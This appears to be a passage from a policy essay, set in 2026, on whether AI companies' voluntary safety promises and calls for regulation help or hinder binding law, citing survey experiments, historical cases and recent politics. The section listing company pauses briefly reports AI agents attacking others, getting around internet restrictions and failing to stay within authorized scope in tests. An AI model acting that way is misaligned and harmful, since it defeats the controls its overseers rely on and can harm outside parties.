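The example assumes that companies keep their promises. If supporters think there is only an even chance of that, a promise to do everything the law would do is worth 5 to them. The law would add another 5, and campaigning for it costs 4, so their distrust keeps them campaigning. The greater danger is a promise that people believe and the company later withdraws, because by then the campaign has disbanded and its supporters must pay to organize again.

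The example also assumes that a campaign always succeeds. If it had a 50% chance of success, a concession worth 2 would be enough to prevent it, because half of the remaining 8 only equals the campaign's cost of 4. With a 30% chance, the supporters would not campaign even if the companies conceded nothing. A president who opposes regulation lowers the chance of success, so companies can concede less and may not need to concede anything.

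Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones. Where an agreement exists and a law does not, the agreement would be a result of the failure to legislate rather than its cause. A promise can also postpone a law without preventing it. In the economic model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility that firms will regulate themselves saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

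### Experiments on promises and the demand for law

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether people behave like the supporters in the example. The researchers asked activists, officials and members of the public for their opinions of six strict environmental measures, including a ban on the sale of bluefin tuna and a requirement that all new cars get at least 60 miles per gallon. After participants gave their opinion of a measure, the researchers described a voluntary step by companies and asked again. Either the whole industry or only half of it took the step, which was either demanding or modest. Tuna companies, for instance, would stop fishing in 40% or in 20% of the waters where the fish live.

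The activists are the most relevant group because they would run a campaign. One sample was 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and another was 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change.

| Voluntary step | Audubon affiliates | Petition signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry, demanding | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| Whole industry, modest | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
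| Half the industry, demanding | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the industry, modest | −1 to −3 | about 0 |

*Change in support for regulation, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Each range covers the results for the first, second and third measure that a participant considered.*

The activists cared much more about how many companies took part than about how much they did. A modest step by everyone reduced their support for regulation several times as much as a demanding step by half the industry. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programmes also reduced support for regulation among voters (1,708 US adults) and officials (two samples, of 923 and 608, mostly from local government). In a later summary, Malhotra (2019) reported simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies took no voluntary action. This fell to 16% when the whole industry took a modest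 step, and to 4% when it took a demanding one. He concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

The order of the questions made some difference. Audubon affiliates who heard about the half-industry promise first, with no fuller one to compare it to, reduced their support by 3 to 6 points, according to the supplement by Malhotra and colleagues. Hearing about the partial promise first is closer to what usually happens, with one or two companies promising something before the rest do.

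These results probably overstate the effect of a promise outside a survey. The researchers told participants to suppose that companies would take the steps, so participants didn't have to decide whether to believe the companies. They also didn't hear an opponent call the promise worthless, which usually happens within hours in politics.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a nationally representative survey experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland, which was debating a popular initiative to make companies liable at home for damage to human rights and the environment in their operations abroad. About 60% of participants supported state intervention to begin with. Voluntary action by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. The referendum in November 2020 was close enough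 that losing a few points of support could decide it. The initiative won a narrow majority of votes but failed because most cantons rejected it, and weaker reporting duties, which parliament had prepared as an alternative, took effect instead.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that companies' announcements could instead increase support for legislation, though the effect varied with people's political orientation. Their two studies tested whether people became more or less willing to make practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs compulsory after companies had adopted them. One possible reason for the increase is that a company's decision to change shows people there is a problem that needs a rule.

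The studies may conflict because Dana and Nadler asked about a law requiring the same practice that companies had adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about a measure far stricter than the voluntary step, such as an outright ban. If so, a promise to use outside evaluators could help a bill that requires them and hurt a bill that would stop the development of more capable models, though nobody has tested this for AI.

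People's general view of business also matters. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults. Those who thought companies and government reinforce each other's efforts were more favourable to self-regulation. Those who thought one side obstructs the other tended to want either self-regulation or government rules, but not both. The survey did not randomly assign these attitudes, so they may not have caused the preferences. The results do suggest that voluntary promises do not automatically take the place of law, and that it may matter whether executives present their promises as a step towards law or as a reason to wait.

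### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

The best-known case of researchers restraining themselves began in July 1974, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about creating bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. No authority could enforce this moratorium, but researchers seem to have observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier.

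The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976. A scientist who broke them could lose a grant, so they had force in universities, but they did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

Legislators got involved despite this restraint, partly because of the publicity. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended legislation, and members of Congress introduced several bills to extend safety rules to all such research, including industry's. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research, but he withdrew his support that September. Congress had passed none of the bills by the end of 1978.

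Historians give self-restraint only part of the credit for that outcome. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), emphasizes that scientific societies and universities lobbied against the bills in 1977, using new evidence that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was unlikely to cause an epidemic. She criticizes how narrowly experts had framed the question of risk. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), points out that the organizers of Asilomar left subjects such as biological weapons off the agenda. Berg took a more favourable view in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, arguing that scientists had won the public's trust because they raised the alarm themselves.

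The timing suggests that these factors worked together. The NIH guidelines were already in force when the bills appeared, so they had not satisfied Congress. But once the estimated danger fell, opponents could point to a working system and ask what a statute would add. In the earlier example, this would mean that the law's value fell from 10 to perhaps 5. With guidelines already providing 3, the remaining gain of about 2 was too small to campaign for.

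The recombinant DNA bills failed mainly because new evidence in 1977 made the research look safer. In 2026, the July attack and the incidents that other companies then disclosed made AI look more dangerous. The promises were also different. Berg's group stopped certain experiments, and at first everyone in the field did the same, whereas most of the AI companies' September promises were about how they would supervise work that continued.

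### The promises of 2026

Embedded evaluators are the most demanding of those promises. Within three months of his pledge, Amodei reported that they were at work at Anthropic. That is quick for a corporate pledge, though the report comes from the company being evaluated. Whether the evaluators help or hinder a law will depend a good deal on what they are allowed to publish. A public finding that a safeguard had failed would give legislators evidence they could not otherwise obtain. If the findings stay confidential, the arrangement mostly reassures people.

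The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies and asks less of them. President Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
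- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, though they said they would meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also has no legal force. It created no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Common Dreams (2026) reported that when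 a reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he said he thought it was "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

If the results of Malhotra and colleagues carry over to AI, the accord threatens binding rules more than the promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September. That promise was demanding and their competitors had not matched it, and such promises hardly changed activists' support. The accord is a modest promise by nearly every leading US developer, and promises of that kind reduced activists' support by 10 to 16 points. Even if Amodei's own commitment was sincere, the accord he signed 17 days later could still be a cause for concern.

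The promises did not satisfy the critics they would have had to win over. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", Representative Yvette Clarke complained of another closed-door meeting, and a group that campaigns against data centres compared the industry to an arsonist applying for a job as a firefighter. Advocacy groups wrote a letter demanding binding standards. Voters do not seem to have been much reassured either. Reuters and Ipsos began interviewing registered voters on September 30, the day after the signing, and most said that Trump and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously. Without answers to the same question from the week before, we cannot rule out a small effect, but a large one seems unlikely. A likely reason, based on the Swiss result, is that promises have little influence on people who do not find them credible.

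The accord also probably did not displace a federal law in the autumn. Two weeks earlier, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Common Dreams reported. With a president so opposed, a statute was already unlikely, and Lyon would expect a government to choose a voluntary agreement in that situation. The accord could do more harm later, if members of Congress who would rather not legislate can say that the problem is already being dealt with.

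Before the accord existed, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had argued that industry should take the lead. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, he told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier to know the technology, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies. His argument has some merit. Methods of testing AI models change within months, while a statute can take years to amend, so a test that legislators wrote in 2026 could soon measure the wrong thing. The companies also employ many of the people who understand the systems best.

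Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aircraft. In those fields legislators usually set the duties and penalties and leave the technical detail to an agency with its own experts, so Johnson's point about expertise supports delegation more than voluntary rules. Johnson also deferred selectively to the industry. Amodei and OpenAI had both just asked for national regulation, and a politician who trusted the companies' judgement would have taken that advice too. Johnson may well have opposed regulation whatever Amodei and OpenAI wrote, so his answer is better evidence of how a politician can use a mixed message than of what the message caused.

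The accord's critics can point to a recent case of a company withdrawing a voluntary promise. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It removed that unconditional pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

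The change has a reasonable defence. A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, as Favaro and Clark argued in June, and it is more honest to withdraw such a pledge openly than to break it later. But anyone who worried less about AI after 2023 because of the pledge lost its protection just as competition made it hard to keep. Anthropic's reasoning also shows why a promise is a poor substitute for law, because the company wants assurance that its competitors will stop too, and its own promise cannot provide that.

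### Promises as a first draft of law

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that these commitments can prepare the way for legislation. Companies try out a practice, learn what it costs and document it, and a legislature can then require it of everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, takes a similar view. It counts developers' earlier commitments to the White House among the existing "building blocks" of a safety system. According to Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws.

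In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, and they said the commitments would last until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later Congress had passed no such rules, which looks like the delay that *Private Politics and Public Regulation* predicts. The states moved faster, and in 2025 California's Senate Bill 53 required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs voluntarily, so the law turned an existing practice into an enforceable duty, though companies still write the frameworks and may revise them.

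The White House accord also leaves room for voluntary promises to become law. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that by early December the leading proposals in Congress included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. This resembles the accord's third layer but is stronger. The overlap is consistent with the accord serving as a first draft of law, but lawmakers had several other models to copy and had not yet agreed on which ideas to put into a final bill.

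One of those models, Illinois's Senate Bill 315, was already law when the companies and Trump signed the voluntary accord. It was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. If Congress codified the accord and overrode state laws at the same time, the national statute could require less of the companies than Illinois does.

The sponsors of the state laws have themselves asked AI companies for a promise. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois were among the five signatories of a statement on September 3. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, describes the laws these three wrote as the country's strongest on frontier AI safety. The statement called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate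 jointly and third parties could verify. The companies would keep working together until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capability.

These legislators had shown they could pass binding rules, but they also asked for voluntary ones because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They wrote that they did not view the framework "as a replacement for robust actions" by states, the federal government or other countries. This counts in favour of the reply, because people who know this legislation well still thought promises were useful after obtaining a law, and saw no contradiction in wanting both.

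The sponsors also wrote, however, that coordinated initiatives to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe. An opponent of regulation could quote that sentence alone, much as Johnson used only part of what the companies said. Like Amodei, the sponsors cannot control how others use their request, even if they state their intention.

The companies' response so far gives legislators little to copy on pace. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, who checks safety controls but not whether the company has slowed down. A limit the companies negotiated together would also run into the antitrust problem for which Amodei wanted a waiver. The companies could not safely grant the sponsors' request in full until a government had acted, so some of the law on pacing may have to come before a voluntary promise to slow down.

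## Whether suspicion of the companies' motives spoils the message

People who do not believe a company's promise may keep demanding a law, as the Swiss experiment suggests. But distrust can also turn people against the law if the company has asked for it. A voter who thinks a chief executive expects to profit from regulation may discount his warning and also oppose the rule because the executive wants it. This opposition does the most harm to binding rules because it can come from people who supported them before the executive spoke.

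The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger found a large effect of this sort in 1986, when they described a nuclear disarmament plan to passers-by and changed only the name of the proposer. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was good for the United States or fair to both sides, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The drop would probably be smaller for an AI company, which is not a hostile superpower. In arms control, one side's gain is also often the other's loss, so it makes sense to ask what the proposer gets out of a plan. But a safety law can benefit both a company and the public, so the company's gain is a reason to oppose the law only if it comes at the public's expense.

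### How a company can profit from regulation

Economists call it *regulatory capture* when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies rather than the public. In the best-known account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

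A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more. Suppose each new model has to pass tests that cost $10 million. The tests add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 20% to the cost of a $50 million one, so the larger developer might welcome them. Amodei's June proposal exempts models below a threshold of computing power, which protects the smallest companies but not those just behind the leaders. Whether such a law amounts to regulatory capture therefore depends on details such as where it sets the threshold, who runs the tests and whether it overrides state laws.

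Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that a selfish interest can help pass a rule that has good moral arguments behind it. His example was the laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported them on principle, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops were closed. Yandle thought that *bootleggers and Baptists* together made regulation more durable than either could alone. On this theory, the companies' commercial interest should make an AI law more likely, though perhaps worse.

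The bootleggers in Yandle's story leave the public argument to the Baptists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in 2023, casting chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. By 2026 the executives were making the moral case themselves, so an opponent of the rules could begin by pointing to what the executives stood to gain.

### Who suspects the companies, and of what

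David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, has made the charge of capture for longer than most. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that supports him. In August he attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for a body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win. That is an objection to slow regulators, who would delay Anthropic's own models too, and it would hold even if Amodei's motives were pure.

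When Amodei published his September essay, Sacks told him to "go ahead", writing that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace of the field and so could slow down without a new law. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his explanation of their motives: they would be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and after the July incident customers wanted reliable models more than powerful ones. If the companies insisted on their preferred regulation first, he would consider it "just another bid for regulatory capture". The next day he told CBS News that China would race ahead if "we just pause all development", which fits poorly with his advice to the two leading companies. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* also mentions that Sacks has invested in SpaceX, whose AI division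 competes with Anthropic, so if a commercial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, his would have to be dismissed too.

Vice President JD Vance felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" and thought it came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Days before Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI companies emphasized security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products, according to *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down.

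Trump rejected the danger itself. On September 13 he blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", and he later called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why industry leaders would want regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). His administration had already opposed most AI rules, so suspicion looks more like an argument for that policy than its source. He may have softened since. By mid-November he had "expressed openness to more guardrails", according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a summary of other outlets' reporting.

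Smaller AI companies make the more concrete complaint that a freeze would lock in the leaders. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that its model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model will dominate the market (WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). He is right about a freeze that stops everyone, because his institute would stay six months behind for as long as it lasted. But a limit on the leaders alone would help his institute. If they slowed to half their current pace while the institute kept its own, it would catch up in a year.

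Amodei gave the smaller companies some reason to expect the less favourable version. He wrote in his September essay that a coordinated strategy would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant the frontier developers' advantage over each other, but a company trying to catch up could easily read it as a plan to keep it behind. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". His co-founder Nick Frosst objected to a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown". A statute that applied only to the most capable models would be neither blanket nor private, so Frosst's objection is much stronger against the antitrust waiver than against binding rules.

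Other critics distrust the proposed evaluators. Huang and Isaac report concerns that Anthropic has too many ties to METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that Amodei mentioned in connection with embedded evaluators. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said that regulation "can't be anyone they know, and they can't write the rules". A law could deal with this by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

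Progressive critics share much of this suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. They object to billionaires writing their own rules and want somebody else to write stricter ones. They can point to OpenAI. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and a month later *Time* reported that his company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. On November 12 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI companies in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. They wrote in the complaint, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, that no industry has the right "to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". Although they distrusted the executives as regulators, they cited warnings by Amodei and Musk as evidence of the danger.

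Some critics connect the calls with Anthropic's planned public share offering, which could value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Talk of dangerous power might impress investors, but a slower development cycle would have mixed effects on the company's value. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* points out that it could save billions of dollars in training costs but let rivals narrow Anthropic's lead. If the rivals had to slow down too, Anthropic could save the money and keep the lead. The share offering is therefore a reason to examine the coordinated steps in Amodei's plan closely, but it is a poor explanation for the step Anthropic took alone.

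### The subscribers' antitrust suit

On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying users nationwide. They say Amodei offered the agreement in his essay and his rivals accepted it in their public replies. Musk replied "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), a Spanish-language commentary. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the employees' letter in July, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

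The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement on pace, because none of the companies had said how much it would slow down. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, does not dispute the danger and said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also accept that a company may slow down on its own, ask Congress for regulation or seek an antitrust exemption.

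Lawyers outside the case make a similar distinction. Legal 500 reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing information about threats lawful, but finds the legal basis for a pact to slow innovation fragile. Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, former antitrust officials in the Biden administration, think companies need no exemption to collaborate on safety. Altman likewise said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

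In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. By November 16 the judge had denied the separation request, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement, and the case was still only a proposed class action.

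The suit may help bring about binding rules by making a voluntary agreement between the companies riskier. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down risk having to pay damages, but the Supreme Court has protected companies that campaign together for a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), it held that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even though they meant to hurt it. A cautious general counsel would therefore prefer a law to an agreement with competitors. The White House accord gave the companies no immunity, and she might also advise against useful safety cooperation that is probably legal.

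### What the companies actually stopped

Halting profitable work would cost the companies money, so it would be a sign that they believe their warnings. In mid-September TechRadar found that none of the companies that supported Amodei's plan had named a future model it would delay as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month, before the essay. Both had also interrupted some of their work during the summer, and more interruptions followed. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios give the details of its August pauses, and Reuters reported the shelved release.

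| Company | What it stopped | How long | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The July attack by its agents |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | The same |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, internal ones briefly, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments, reported August 31 | Incidents during its own evaluations |
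| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Open-ended, from late September | An agent got around internet restrictions |
| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, reported September 28 | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, reported November 30 | Work on security and alignment, as part of pacing |

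Only the last of these was tied to the pacing proposal. The others followed an incident or a failed test at the company itself, and Sacks's explanation fits them well, since a company that cared only about lawsuits and customers would also stop after its agents had attacked somebody. OpenAI's open-ended halt probably cost more than anything Anthropic did, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI believes in pacing, because a company can halt or delay work without supporting pacing. Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, yet he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September.

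Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity because no new accident forced it, but it was short and the company itself reported it. Lobbying records and company-linked election spending are also useful tests because they show what a company pays for when a specific bill is at stake.

### Facebook asks for regulation, 2019 to 2021

Facebook's public requests for internet regulation illustrate why people look at lobbying. In March 2019 Zuckerberg asked in the *Washington Post* for new rules on harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability (the ability to move one's data to another service). The Federal Trade Commission was then investigating the company's handling of personal data, and fined it $5 billion that July. Facebook also ran advertisements calling for updated internet regulations. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that large platforms should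 keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, but a new competitor would have had to build them.

Facebook opposed measures that threatened its business more directly. In 2020 it helped launch the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that campaigned against stricter antitrust law, and it spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying that year. It also fought a package of antitrust bills that the House Judiciary Committee approved in June 2021. The main bills never reached a vote of the full House. Facebook had endorsed a bill on online political advertising in 2018, but by the end of 2021 Congress had passed no law on that subject, no general privacy law and no new rules on harmful content.

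Suspicion probably did not cause most of this failure. Republicans thought the platforms removed too many posts, while Democrats thought they removed too few. On privacy, the parties disagreed about state laws and about whether individuals should be able to sue. Facebook risked little by asking for regulation in general, because Congress was unlikely to agree on any.

European legislators were also suspicious, and they passed a law. When Facebook published its ideas on content regulation in February 2020, Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, dismissed them as insufficient and said companies would have to adapt to Europe's rules. His distrust led him to want a stronger rule than Facebook had offered. In 2022 the European Union adopted its Digital Services Act, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

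Anthropic and OpenAI have been more specific than Facebook was, so a sceptic can compare the draft and the bills they backed with what their lobbyists later say about those texts. Facebook's record is a good reason to do so before accepting a request as sincere.

### Self-interest and the merits of a rule

Defenders of the calls can accept much of the suspicion and still want the law. DuPont, the leading producer of the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, began to support international limits on them in the late 1980s, when it expected to profit from substitutes. The limits were still a good idea, and the ozone layer is recovering. Rejecting them because DuPont stood to gain would have been a mistake, though legislators would have been right to keep DuPont from choosing the permitted substitutes.

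The defenders answer the demand to "just stop" with Favaro and Clark's point that a company slowing down alone falls behind its competitors. This argument is weaker for the leading companies than they suggest, because a company with a lead can give up some of it. The argument is stronger when two companies are nearly level, because each needs assurance that the other will slow down too. The separate slowdowns that Sacks and the antitrust plaintiffs would accept don't give that assurance. A law could give it within the United States without any agreement between the companies, though it would not bind Chinese developers.

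Some of the requests would also bind the company making them. In June, Amodei proposed giving the government the power to halt releases, and Anthropic would be among the first companies subject to it. Stigler would reply that an established company may accept such a burden if newcomers find it heavier. The proposal is therefore only moderately good evidence of sincerity, but it would give a large power to an administration whose vice president has compared the company's request to a Trojan horse.

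There is hardly any evidence that suspicion changed a legislator's position. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that developers were free to slow down but "their competitors won't". He did not question Amodei's motives, and his remark resembles the companies' own argument for a rule that covers everyone. During the Facebook debate, Senator Ron Wyden did warn that weakening the platforms' legal immunity would entrench Facebook. But he had helped write the immunity into law in 1996 and had defended it ever since, so Zuckerberg's request gave him another argument for a view he already held.

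Politicians' trust in the companies does not predict their positions on regulation very well either. Vance and Senator Warren both distrusted the companies, but Vance was wary of the regulation the companies wanted, while Warren wanted binding rules. Representative Lieu, who already favoured regulation, linked the employees' letter to a proposed AI "kill-switch" bill. Suspicion would be more likely to influence a legislator with no settled view, who could see Sacks's argument as a respectable reason to do nothing.

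## Whether the calls strengthen or weaken campaigns for a pause or a ban

Campaigners for a pause, or for a ban on superintelligence, share much of this suspicion of the companies, but they also quote the companies' warnings. The campaigners' demands predate the executives' calls. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the 2023 letter that asked for a pause of at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI organizes marches, and ControlAI lobbies legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for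 binding rules on the most powerful systems.

The executives may have made demands for a pause or a ban more respectable. A legislator who would have been embarrassed to propose slowing AI in 2023 can now cite the head of Anthropic. But a slowdown also gives worried legislators something milder to support, and people who still want a halt may look extreme by comparison.

### What a milder option does to a stronger one

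Suppose 100 legislators have to choose between a pause and no law. Ten want a pause, and another 30 would vote for it because they want some law and it is the only one on offer. The pause gets 40 votes and fails. Then a company proposes mandatory testing. The 30 prefer it to a pause, 25 legislators who opposed the pause can accept it, and the ten who want a pause think it is better than nothing, so it passes with 65 votes. Only ten legislators still favour the pause, but the country has its first binding rule. If the company had instead offered a voluntary promise that satisfied the 30, the pause would have lost those same 30 votes and there would be no law.

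The September polls suggest that many supporters of a pause would settle for a slowdown. Close to half of Public First's respondents chose a pause over continuing, but few Americans chose a complete stop when CBS News also gave them the option of a slowdown. Stopping completely sounds more drastic than pausing, so the wording probably explains some of the difference.

Campaigners for an AI freeze often cite the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a web page for a protest in October 2026, credits the million people who filled New York's Central Park on June 12, 1982, with making Washington and Moscow back away from nuclear war. The campaign had less success in Congress. That August, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a resolution for an immediate nuclear weapons freeze with a version the Reagan administration preferred, which called for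 negotiated reductions first and a freeze afterwards. This let members oppose the campaign and still tell voters they had supported a freeze.

In May 1983 the House passed a resolution closer to the campaigners' demand, by 278 votes to 149. It had no legal force, the Senate rejected a freeze, and the House voted later that month to fund the new MX missile. The historian Lawrence Wittner still credits the movement with pushing Reagan towards the negotiations that produced a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

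Amodei's second essay on pacing takes a position similar to that of the milder resolution, though his proposal would bind companies. He rejects a pause, and legislators who also oppose one can now quote the executive best known for worrying about AI. But he has adopted part of what the campaigners want. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. A company that missed a threshold would have to pause until it met it.

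### The radical flank effect

Sociologists use the term *radical flank effect* for the way a movement's extreme wing changes support for its moderates. Herbert Haines developed the idea in the 1980s, after finding that moderate civil rights organizations in the United States raised more money from outside donors as Black militancy grew in the 1960s. The effect is positive if radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if they discredit the whole movement.

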